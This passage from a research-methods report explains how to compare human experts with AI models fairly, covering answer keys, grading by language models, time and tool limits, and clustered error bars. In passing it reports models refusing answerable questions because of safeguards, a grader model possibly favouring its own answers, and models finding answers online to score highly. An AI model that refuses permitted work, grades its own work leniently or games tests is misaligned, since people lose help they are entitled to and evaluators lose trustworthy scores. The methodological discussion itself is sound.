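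For numerical questions, someone also has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. Sehwag and colleagues asked experts to set a range for each answer. For one SciPredict question, about drift in an optical device, the accepted range is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels, a tolerance of 10% either way. For another, about how fast a material responds to light, it is 0.0022 ± 0.002 seconds, so the highest acceptable answer is about 20 times the lowest. For the particle-collision question, it is 0.25 to 0.40, which the question writer estimated from the position of marks on a graph. The expert's answer of 0.4 was at the top of this range, so a slightly different reading of the graph would have made it wrong.

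Researchers should have specialists who did not write the questions check the answer key before the study. Afterwards, they can recheck questions on which most experts or most model runs disagreed with the key. The reviewers should not know who gave which answer. They should also check a random sample of the remaining questions, because reviewing only the model's mistakes can raise its score but never lower it.

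### When the key is expert opinion

Some questions, such as whether a skin lesion has an irregular border, are matters of judgment, with no answer that researchers can look up. Researchers often use the majority opinion of several experts as the answer key, but this gives those experts an advantage when they are scored against it, because each one's own vote helped decide the answer.

Suppose three experts and a model all answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each expert will agree with the experts' majority answer 75% of the time, but the model will agree with it only 50% of the time, so the experts will seem far better even though all four are guessing.

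Leave-one-out scoring removes this advantage. Researchers set one expert aside and compare that expert and the model with the remaining experts. They then repeat this for every expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this idea to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator, meaning someone who labels or rates items. For categories such as "regular" and "irregular", the test works as follows:

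1. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining experts agree with the model, and what share agree with the expert who was set aside.
2. Find the fraction of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the expert's. Call this *m*. Find the fraction on which the expert's share is at least as high as the model's, and call this *h*. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether *m* is greater than *h* − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model.
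4. Repeat for every expert, correct for having run several tests, and count how many experts the model "wins" against. The model passes if it wins against at least half.

Suppose that on 100 items the model agrees better with the other experts on 15, the expert does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so *m* = 0.80 and *h* = 0.85. Calderon and colleagues use an ε of 0.2 for experts, so the model's score must be significantly above 0.65. The item-by-item differences between the expert's and the model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.59, which gives a standard error of 0.059. The test statistic is (0.05 − 0.20) ÷ 0.059 ≈ −2.5, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.7%. The model therefore wins the comparison, although it did slightly worse than the expert.

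A pass therefore means that the model is good enough to use, given its lower cost, not that it beats the experts. With ε set to zero, the model in this example would not win.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on the tenth, in which experts compared two chatbot conversations. Within the dataset of skin lesion images, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

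The test measures agreement with experts, so a model would score highest by always giving the majority answer. A model that was right when all the experts were wrong would lose. Researchers could also make a model look good by comparing it with weak annotators. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the annotators and report how often they agree with one another. If agreement is low, Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 and more items.

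This method was designed for studies in which the same annotators label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it for studies in which the annotators vary between items. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a few human answers to each one, then replaces one human answer with the model's. The model passes if the mixed panels agree with one another about as well as the all-human panels do. About 100 items were often enough.

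### Deciding who answers what

Experts have limited time, so researchers must choose between having many experts answer a few questions each and having a few experts answer many. Suppose a study has 120 questions and can collect 600 expert answers, experts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and question difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows how much the average score would typically vary depending on which experts and questions the researchers happened to pick.

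| Plan | Variation from the choice of experts | Variation from the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 experts answer all 120 questions | 4.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 30 experts answer the same 20 questions | 1.8 points | 4.5 points |
| 30 experts answer 20 questions each, covering all 120 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

Each figure is a standard error, such as 10 ÷ √5 ≈ 4.5. Splitting up the questions gives the most precise average for the same 600 answers. But having every expert answer every question makes individual experts easy to compare and lets the researchers form a panel from the same people on every question. In the tropical disease study described earlier, all seven experts answered every question.

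Researchers can split the questions among experts in two ways. With fixed blocks, they divide the 120 questions into six sets of 20 and give each set to five experts. This is simple and gives each block its own stable panel. But if the experts on one block score highly, nobody can tell whether they are better or their questions were easier. Putting a few shared questions in every block helps to distinguish the two.

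With balanced random subsets, each expert gets a different set of 20 questions. Researchers can make these sets by shuffling five copies of the full question list separately and cutting each copy into six sets. This produces 30 sets, with each question appearing in five of them. Experts whose sets come from different copies share about three questions on average, so a statistical model can use the overlaps to estimate how difficult each question is. If the test covers several subjects, researchers should shuffle and divide each subject separately so that everyone gets the same mix. Uneven mixes can reverse the result of a comparison, as the section on subject categories explains.

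Random subsets are usually the best choice for comparing a model with the average expert. The model can answer all 120 questions, and the researchers can compare each expert's score with the model's score on the same 20 questions. The drawback is that the panel changes from question to question. Under any of these plans, the analysis must account for the clustering of answers from the same person.

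### Grading open answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but marking an explanation takes judgment. Graders who know that a model wrote an answer may be harsher or more generous than they would be with a colleague. The safest approach is to remove names, put all answers in the same format, mix the experts' and the model's answers in random order and have at least two people grade each one. Style can still reveal the author, so researchers should ask graders to guess who wrote each answer and report how often they were right.

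Many studies now use a language model as the grader. LALA gives some idea of how much this affects scores. Eleven specialists in linguistics, philosophy and literature wrote 236 open questions with ideal answers, and 17 models answered the questions. Six of the specialists marked the answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, used the same instructions to mark the models' answers to reworded versions of 222 questions.

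On those questions, the human graders gave an average of 39.7% of the available marks, compared with 33.4% from Sol. The human graders and Sol ranked 132 of the 136 pairs of models in the same order. But their scores differed by at least one mark out of two in about a fifth of the comparisons on individual questions.

Foster and colleagues cannot say how much of this difference comes from the grading, because Sol and the human graders marked different answers. The human graders could also see which model had written each answer. Each answer had only one human score, so the study could not measure how often two human graders would have disagreed.

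The difference between the graders also varied from model to model:

| Model that answered | Human graders | Sol as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 Base | 2.7% | 7.9% |

Sol scored its own answers only four points lower than the human graders did, but scored those of the other two leading models ten to twelve points lower. It may be biased toward its own answers, although the different sets of answers could also explain the gap. Sol scored the weakest models higher than the human graders did.

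If people marked the experts' answers and Sol marked the model's, these differences between graders could account for an entire ten-point gap between the experts and the model. Adding six points to every score from Sol would not solve the problem, because the difference between its scores and people's is not constant. The same graders have to mark both sets of answers. Only models answered the questions in LALA, so its results cannot show whether any of them did better than a linguist.

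A grader can come close to the human average and still make bad judgments. Qwen3 14B, a much smaller model, gave an average score of 41.5%, which was closer to the human graders' average than Sol's was. Yet it ranked second a model that both Sol and the human graders ranked eleventh. In one question, a woman asks a man where he got a gardener's number, and he jokes that he picked it up in a vintage shop, meaning his colourful shirt, because "number" can also mean a striking piece of clothing. One model explained the joke with an invented story about a vinyl record, and Qwen gave this explanation full marks while Sol gave it zero.

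Before relying on an automated grader, researchers should have people mark a random sample of the same answers. The sample should include answers from both the experts and the model, because the grader may mark one group less accurately than the other.

### SciPredict's results

In SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues matched experts to questions by subfield, but the match was not always close. The expertise they list for questions on quantum and atomic physics includes zoology. About three-quarters of the experts had doctorates. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 39 people, which would mean each person answered about ten questions.

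The experts scored 20.25%, which corresponds to 82 correct answers out of 405. This suggests that the score uses one expert's answer to each question, so the study cannot show whether a second expert would have agreed. Six of the 15 models scored higher, and the best was Gemini 3 Pro at 25.3%.

The standard error of the experts' score is about two percentage points, or more if answers from the same person are positively correlated. The 95% confidence interval is therefore at least as wide as 16% to 24%, so most of the models' scores are too close to the experts' score to distinguish. The published error bars for the models cover variation between three runs, but not the choice of questions.

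The total also hides large differences between types of question:

| Type of question | Number | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 162 | 26.5% | 36.2% |
| Written answer | 131 | 22.1% | 22.4% |
| Number | 112 | 8.9% | 12.8% |

The multiple-choice questions had three or four options, so guessing would have scored at least 25%. The experts scored barely higher than that. Most of Gemini's lead over the experts came from these questions, and their scores on written answers were nearly the same.

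A written answer counts toward the score only if it makes every point on a list. One question about fear in mice has seven required points. Somebody with a 90% chance of making each point, independently of the others, would have a 48% chance of making all seven. The experts made 36% of the required points on average but gave complete answers to 22% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro graded the answers and was also one of the models in the comparison. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5.2 and found no statistically significant difference.

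How the models compared with the experts also depended on the subject. The experts answered 9 of the 102 chemistry questions correctly, and all 15 models did better. In physics, the experts scored 26%, and only Claude Opus 4.5 beat them, by less than half a percentage point.

### With and without background knowledge

Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models and the human experts a second version of each question, which included relevant facts that experts had collected from earlier research. This raised the models' accuracy by about three points on average. The human experts improved only from 82 correct answers to 85. Ten models scored higher than the human experts with the added facts, compared with six without them.

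The experts may have gained less from the background because they answered each question first without it and then again after reading it. People are often reluctant to change an answer they have just defended. In the particle-collision example, the expert gave the same answer and almost the same explanation twice. The models answered the two versions separately. Giving the background to a random half of the experts from the start would have made the comparison fairer.

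The models were poor at supplying this background themselves. When Sehwag and colleagues asked them to write down useful facts before answering, accuracy usually fell. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini dropped from 19.8% to 15.0%.

### Comparing confidence as well as accuracy

Two people with the same accuracy may not be equally useful, because one may know which of their own answers to trust. In SciPredict, experts rated how predictable each outcome was on a scale from 1 to 5. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models used the same scale but were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

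The experts answered only 82 questions correctly, so if they were right on 80% of the questions they gave the top rating, there were at most about 100 such questions. The 80% figure may therefore rest on few questions, but it is still far above 5%. The models also did better on questions that the experts rated as predictable, so a laboratory could use experts' ratings to decide which of a model's predictions to take seriously.

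The models' ratings carried some information. Gemini 3 Pro gave numerical questions an average predictability rating of 2.5, compared with 3.9 for multiple-choice questions, and it was much less accurate on the numerical questions. But the models were often far too confident. Qwen3 235B rated its confidence at 4.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 for the experts, and was right 17% of the time.

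A scale from 1 to 5 can show whether accuracy rises with confidence, but not whether someone is overconfident by a particular amount, because a 4 has no fixed meaning. Researchers can instead ask both sides for the probability that each answer is correct and calculate the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

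Suppose an expert and two models each answer 100 questions and get 20 right. The expert is 80% confident in ten answers, eight of which are right, and 13% confident in the other 90, 12 of which are right. The expert's Brier score is about 0.12. One model assigns 20% confidence to every answer and scores 0.16. The other assigns 90% to every answer and scores 0.65. All three have the same accuracy, but only the expert can pick out ten predictions worth acting on.

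## Giving people and models fair conditions

A pharmacologist at work can look things up, ask a colleague and spend a morning on one problem. In a study, the same person may get two minutes and no books, while the model gets a search engine and several worked examples. The scores then partly reflect these conditions, so researchers need to decide in advance what each side may use.

### Identical conditions or the best for each side

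One approach is to make the conditions as similar as possible for people and models. If both get the same instructions, no reference material and one attempt, a gap between their scores probably reflects a difference in knowledge or reasoning. This design can support a claim such as "the model knows more pharmacology than the average pharmacologist".

The other approach lets each side work as well as it can. The pharmacologist gets the usual databases and a realistic amount of time, and the model gets a carefully written prompt and its normal tools. The results can support a prediction about use, such as "a hospital would get more correct answers from the model than from its pharmacists".

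Testing people and models from memory can give the opposite result from testing both with reference tools. Suppose pharmacologists score 50% from memory and 80% with databases, while a model scores 65% from memory and 75% with web search. The model knows more, but the pharmacologists would serve a hospital better. A study that compared pharmacologists without databases to a model with web search would find a 25-point lead for the model, which measures neither the difference in knowledge nor the difference in usefulness to a hospital.

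The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar distinction in its guide for comparisons between models. Scoring should always be the same for every model, it says, but prompts and settings need to match only when that suits the evaluation's purpose. If a prompt works badly for one model, the result shows little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

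### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a person or system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

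A test format can hide a language model's ability in the same way. Earlier research had found that people were better than models at matching verbs to nouns in nested sentences. For example, after "The lawyers that the banker near the windows", the next word should be "trusts" rather than "trust", because its subject is "banker". In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) noticed that the people had completed 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models had received no instructions or examples.

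Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Without examples, the model did worse than chance on two difficult sentence types. When Lampinen put two simpler, correct sentences before each question, the model made fewer errors than people on every type. With eight sentences, its error rate was below 10% on every type. People had also needed practice, since in the original data they were close to chance when they first saw the hardest sentences. The comparison still isn't exact, because the people worked in Italian and looked for grammatical errors, while the model chose between English verbs. But the original gap was not good evidence that models lacked the ability.

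Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that formats requiring additional skills lowered scores on reasoning, word prediction and grammar tasks, especially for models with fewer parameters and less training data. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that a meaningful comparison needs these extra demands to be similar for people and models. On specialist questions, an expert might know the right drug but lose the mark because the answer form accepts only one spelling.

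Making the demands on people and models similar sometimes requires giving them different materials. Researchers had reported that as pieces of a photograph get smaller, people suddenly stop recognising the object, while computer vision models get worse gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces using people's responses. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that this difference did not hold under more equal conditions. Firestone explains that when the pieces came from the model's own responses, its accuracy also dropped suddenly. BrainBench also treated models differently, using perplexity to score them instead of asking them to choose an abstract.

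A difference that remains after careful matching is more likely to be real, but a low score is still much weaker evidence about what all models can do than about the particular model and setup tested. Firestone discusses vision models that could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, and concludes that this failure probably reflected a deep limitation. Funke and colleagues later trained a different network of the same general type on 28,000 examples, and it reached high accuracy.

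### The framework of Cowley and colleagues

Cowley and colleagues offer three principles for measuring human performance:

1. Design the task around the differences between people and algorithms. Researchers list what the task demands of people, such as memory and attention, and what advantages people bring, such as past experience.
2. Match the questions. Both sides answer the same ones or, if there are too many for people, sets with the same mix of types and difficulty.
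3. Follow good practice from psychology. This includes a small pilot study, a random order of questions, fair pay, ethical review, and reporting how much participants differ.

A demonstration of the framework tested learning from a single example. Participants saw five pictures of each of five kinds of object, then one picture of a new kind, and sorted further pictures into these six groups. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so participants could not use what they knew about real ones. The groups had letters instead of names, and blurred pictures reminded participants of each group so that the task would not become a memory test. After quality checks, 134 participants remained.

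| | Easy, five examples | Easy, one example | Hard, five examples | Hard, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.6% | 95.8% | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| Algorithm | 92.7% | 54.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

Unlike people, the algorithm did far worse on groups it had seen only once. The shapes were new to everyone, so people's familiarity with ordinary objects can't explain this difference. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that participants simply compared each picture with the blurred reminders.

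A study of experts would apply the first principle differently. It should preserve the benefit of past experience, because that is what makes someone an expert. But it should remove irrelevant burdens, for example by keeping a long case description on the screen while the expert answers.

### Instructions, practice and time

Experts and models should receive the same description of the task, the scoring rule and the answer format. If experts get three practice questions with answers, the model can get the same three in its prompt. A pilot with a few experts will show whether they understand what they have to do.

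Time is harder to match, because a model can produce in seconds an answer that would take a person an hour to write. A study that makes claims about knowledge should set a limit long enough that hardly any experts run out of time, while one that makes claims about practical use should give them about as long as they have at work. Researchers can use the pilot to set the limit, and can record how long each answer takes.

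A tight time limit can change the result. Suppose an expert reaches only 32 of 40 questions and gets 24 right. The expert's accuracy is 60%, because unanswered questions count as not correct, but precision, the share of answered questions that are correct, is 75%. A model that answers every question and gets 70% right has higher accuracy than the expert but lower precision. Researchers should therefore report how many questions people did not reach.

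### Access to reference material

In *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2024) measured how much reference material helps. Each item in their test, StatQA, consists of a description of a data table and a question about it. A correct answer must name the relevant columns and every suitable statistical method, with no mistakes. Three postgraduate statistics students and three from other technical subjects watched a tutorial video, then answered both from memory (closed-book) and with information about when each method applies (open-book).

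The table compares them with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which had one worked example in both conditions.

| | Without reference information | With reference information |
|---|---|---|
| Students of other subjects | 18.1% | 34.5% |
| Statistics students | 23.3% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 64.8% |

The reference information added 30 points for the statistics students and 16 for the others. When the students answered from memory, the two groups were only five points apart, so a closed-book test would have missed most of the advantage of statistical training on this task.

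Zhu and colleagues conclude that models with ordinary prompts remain behind people trained in statistics. They compare open-book students (53.4%) with models that did not have the reference information (49.4% for GPT-4o). Under similar conditions, GPT-4o scored 26 points higher than the students when neither had the information and 11 points higher when both did.

The human scores are also imprecise. The students answered about a tenth as many questions as the models, and the percentages are consistent with 116 answers per group in each mode. Even if these answers were independent, the standard error of the 53.4% score would be 4.6 points, so the students' four-point lead over GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty about statistics students in general is larger because each group had only three people.

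Internet access is another problem because both models and people may find the questions and answers online. The network's guide lists searching for answers as one way that models score highly without solving a task, and advises evaluators to turn off internet access unless the task needs it. One solution is to give models and people the same fixed collection of textbooks and articles, after checking that it doesn't contain the questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe the resources that human participants had, since readers can't interpret a human score without this information.

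### Pay, fatigue and permission to abstain

An expert who earns the same fee for careful and careless answers may not try very hard. A bonus for each correct answer encourages effort but also gives people a reason to cheat, so bonuses suit supervised sessions better than unsupervised ones. For models, the wording of the prompt can affect how thorough the answers are.

Unlike models, people get tired. If experts' accuracy falls from 70% at the start of a long session to 50% at the end, an average of 60% partly measures stamina. Cowley and colleagues point out that fatigue is useful if the study is about tiring work, but otherwise researchers should try to prevent it. They can split the test into shorter sessions and give each person the questions in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. Comparing accuracy in the first and last quarters of the session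 will show whether fatigue was a problem. Practice can have the opposite effect, as it did in the grammar experiment.

Experts and models also need the same rule about leaving questions blank. Suppose an expert is fairly sure about 60 of 100 four-option questions and gets 54 of them right. If the expert leaves the other 40 blank, accuracy is 54% and precision (the share of answered questions that are correct) is 90%. Guessing on those 40 would add about ten correct answers, bringing both accuracy and precision to about 64%. If the prompt tells the model always to answer but the expert may abstain, the difference in instructions could shift the accuracy comparison by about ten points.

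A penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *k* points and a blank earns nothing, someone with a probability *p* of being right should answer only when

*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a skipped question earns zero. If a wrong answer loses one third of a point, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 25%, which is the chance of guessing correctly among four options. If a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold is 50%. Experts and models can only take the penalty into account when deciding whether to answer if they know about it, so it belongs in both sets of instructions.

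Safeguards may also make a model refuse questions it could answer correctly. For a claim about use, a refusal should count as not correct, because the user gets no answer. For a claim about knowledge, researchers should report refusals separately. The network asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on.

### Prompts, tools, reasoning effort and attempts

Researchers often try several prompts before choosing one. If they choose it using the same questions that produce the final score, some of the improvement will be luck. For example, suppose ten prompts are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of the ten will score about three points above the average. This bias favours the model, just as keeping only the highest-scoring experts favours the humans.

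To avoid this, the network's guide recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators examine two to five questions to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% of the total to choose prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. These percentages are a starting point, and a study with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning. Experts save time because they need to answer only the final set. But with 200 questions, this would leave only 40 to 60 for the comparison, so it may be better to write additional questions for tuning.

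Many recent models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much work they do before answering. Higher settings usually cost more and improve scores, though the improvement depends on the subject. Studies should use the best-performing setting to support claims about a model's highest ability, and the setting users get to support claims about a product. Reports should also name the company that ran the model, because providers can run the same model with different limits and settings.

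If the model can use a calculator, run code or search the web, the expert in a matched comparison should have equivalent help. The FrontierMath results showed why the number of attempts should match too.

### A comparison of novices, experts and models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared four groups on difficult biology questions: novices with language models, novices without them, experts, and models working alone. For the written questions, the novices were ten people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Each alternated between tasks with models and tasks without.

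| Group | Time per question | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15–30 minutes | Anything except language models and colleagues |
| Novices without models | 90 minutes or more | Internet, without AI search features |
| Novices with models | 90 minutes or more | Internet and several language models |

Novices with models scored higher than experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. They scored 27.7% on a virology test, where experts scored 22.2%, and 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, where experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

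The novices had at least three times as long as the experts, and the experts had no model, so these results don't show that a model gives a novice an expert's ability. Extra time alone was not enough for the novices, since those without models scored only 5.1% on the virology test and 10.4% on the human pathogens test, and their scores mostly stayed flat as they worked. But experts might have made better use of another hour, because they know what to look up.

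Zhang and colleagues may already have the data for a fairer comparison. Novices submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, so researchers could compare their first guesses with the experts' final answers. The study was also small, with two novices assigned to each of 60 virology questions. Even if all 120 answers were independent, the novices' score would have a standard error of about four points, so their 5.5-point lead over the experts could be due to chance.

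The comparison between novices with and without models is stronger because both groups had the same time limits. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised novices' accuracy across all the tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. On the human pathogens test, the average model and the assisted novices both scored 41%. The assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of very difficult questions, scoring 27.8% against the best model's 21.1%. A few participants found questions from this test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

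A small mistake in the instructions can spoil a comparison. In one longer task, Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the participants' prompt for the last stage. That part covered three of the ten marking criteria, so they marked people on the other seven but models on all ten. The participants had also received a key scientific paper that the models had to find for themselves. Two of the four models refused most or all of the questions, and refusals scored zero. The scores on this task are therefore weak evidence of whether people or models are better at it.

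### Keeping AI help out of a human baseline

If experts secretly use a model, their score moves towards the model's. Suppose experts would score 50% on their own and a model scores 75%. If one in five of the experts' answers comes from that model, they will score

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 75% = 55%.

The gap shrinks from 25 points to 20. If the experts are truly better than the model, copying lowers their score and also shrinks the gap. Either way, the study is more likely to report that the two perform equally well.

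There is good evidence that participants in online studies use language models to write their answers, although it comes mostly from general paid workers rather than experts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025. They recorded typing, pasting and tab switching to identify written answers that probably came from a language model. The share of suspected users ranged from under 10% on Prolific, a recruitment platform, to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

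Asking people not to use AI may reduce its use. Xu and Malkin suspected none of the 50 Prolific participants who received this request of using AI, and at most four of the 50 who did not, so the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use but lowered answer quality.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use. The most common signs were a typical AI writing style and suspiciously fast answers, and only five researchers had used automatic detectors. The survey also provides limited evidence that highly educated participants use AI, since nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in part of it. The survey had not asked them to avoid AI.

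None of these signs is proof. Xu and Malkin did not know for certain who had used a model, and AI-writing detectors are unreliable, particularly on short answers. Multiple-choice tests are even harder to monitor, because a participant can read an answer on a phone and click the same option, but researchers can check whether experts who get a question wrong tend to choose the same wrong option as a popular model. People and models can share a misconception, so the best comparison is with the mistakes of experts who took the test under supervision.

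Prevention is therefore more reliable than detection. The safest method is to test experts in person or over a supervised video call. If this is impossible, researchers can explain why AI help would ruin the study, record typing and pasting with participants' consent, and ask about AI use afterwards without threatening to withhold pay. The rules should cover search engines, because many now put an AI-written answer above the results. Zhang and colleagues told novices in the group without models to use Google's "Web" tab, which avoids these summaries. They also logged every request to the models on their platform. Most participants on the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers.

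Researchers should decide before the study how to handle suspicious answers. Velutharambath and colleagues found that, of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 57% had excluded the affected answers and 14% had included them without special treatment. Excluding answers because they are fast or fluent could remove some of the best experts, so it is sensible to report the baseline with and without the suspicious answers.

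### When experts should use AI

Experts working without AI are the right comparison for a claim about what people know. But if most specialists in a field already use language models, that comparison gives a poor estimate of what a hospital or company would lose by replacing its experts with a model. For that question, the better comparison is experts working with their usual tools, including AI.

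The most informative design measures experts alone, experts with a model, and the model alone. Each expert can answer a random half of the questions with the model and the other half without it. Suppose experts score 60% alone and the model scores 75%. If experts with the model score 82%, they are adding something the model lacks. If they score 70%, the model is helping them, but they are sometimes rejecting its correct answers, as the novices probably did.

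The report should name the exact model the experts used and say how much practice they had with it. In the novice study, a new model became available halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it. A study should also give the assisted experts the same model that it tests alone. Otherwise, a difference between their results might reflect a newer model rather than the experts' contribution.

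## Deciding what counts as one observation

A study in which eight experts each answer 50 questions collects 400 answers, but from only eight people. The unit of analysis is what a statistical test counts as one independent observation, such as a person, a question, a run or a single answer. Researchers who choose too small a unit make their results look more certain than they are.

### The design effect

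Answers from the same person are clustered. Strong experts tend to get more questions right than weak ones, so one of a person's answers partly predicts their others. The within-person correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between people. It is 0 if everyone is equally able, and 1 if each person gets either everything right or everything wrong.

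If each person answers *k* questions, the design effect is

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. If each respondent answers 50 questions and the correlation between answers from the same respondent is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so 400 answers provide about as much information as 116 independent ones.

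Even a correlation of 0.05 means that the experts differ quite a lot in accuracy. If average accuracy is 60%, the variance of answers marked 0 or 1 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Five percent of this is 0.012, and the square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so the experts' true accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

Suppose eight experts give 400 answers in total and average 60%, while a model scores 67%. Treating all 400 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.4 points and a two-sided p-value of about 0.4%, which looks like strong evidence that the model is better. Treating them as equivalent to 116 independent answers gives a standard error of 4.5 points and, with only eight experts, a p-value of about 17%. If the model were exactly as accurate as the average expert, treating all 400 answers as independent would still produce a significant difference in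 about 29% of studies, rather than the intended 5%.

More questions are a poor substitute for more people, as the table shows for the same correlation.

| Experts | Questions each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 116 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 182 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 276 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 154 |

If the intraclass correlation between answers from the same expert is 0.05, eight experts can provide no more information about experts in general than 8 ÷ 0.05 = 160 independent answers would, however many questions they answer.

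### Related questions and repeated runs

Questions can also form clusters, for example when several concern the same patient. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for this:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> (*s*<sub>ic</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>jc</sub> − *s̄*)]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of questions, *s*<sub>ic</sub> is the score on question *i* in cluster *c*, and *s̄* is the average score. For each pair of questions in the same cluster, the formula multiplies the two scores' differences from the average, then adds up the products. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

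Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Squaring the MGSM ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 MGSM answers gave as much information as about 700 independent ones.

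Reworded versions of the same question are not independent observations. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six versions of most questions and counted the question, rather than the version, as the independent unit. Kaplan also cites Messing's (2026) finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

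Repeated runs are clustered too, because a model tends to get the same questions right each time. In the invented example near the start of this report, the model answered ten questions three times each and got 21 of the 30 answers right. Treating these as 30 independent answers gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30), or 8.4 percentage points. But the answers were not independent, since on eight of the ten questions the model was right in all three runs or wrong in all three.

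Miller advises averaging the repeated answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. In the example, six questions have an average of 1, two have 0, one has ⅔ and one has ⅓. The standard error is 13.6 points. It would have been 15.3 points for a single run with seven correct answers, so the two extra runs reduced it by only 1.7 points.

Miller explains this by splitting the variance of the average score into two parts:

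variance = (*V*<sub>questions</sub> + *V*<sub>answers</sub> ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*,

where *V*<sub>questions</sub> is the variation in the model's chance of success from question to question, *V*<sub>answers</sub> is the randomness in its answers to the same question, and *K* is the number of runs. Extra runs reduce only the second part. If the model's chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, four runs instead of one halve the variance, but even an unlimited number of runs would remove only two-thirds of it.

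### Paired differences

When two sides answer the same questions, researchers can subtract one side's score from the other's on each question. These paired differences remove the difficulty that both sides share. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference on question *i* and *d̄* is the average difference, Miller's paired standard error is

SE(paired) = √[Σ<sub>i</sub> (*d*<sub>i</sub> − *d̄*)² ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1))].

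The same quantity can be written as

√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>),

where SE<sub>A</sub> and SE<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' own standard errors and *r* is the correlation between their question scores. For clustered questions, Miller's formula is equivalent to

SE(paired, clustered) = (1/*n*) × √[Σ<sub>c</sub> (Σ<sub>i</sub> (*d*<sub>ic</sub> − *d̄*))²].

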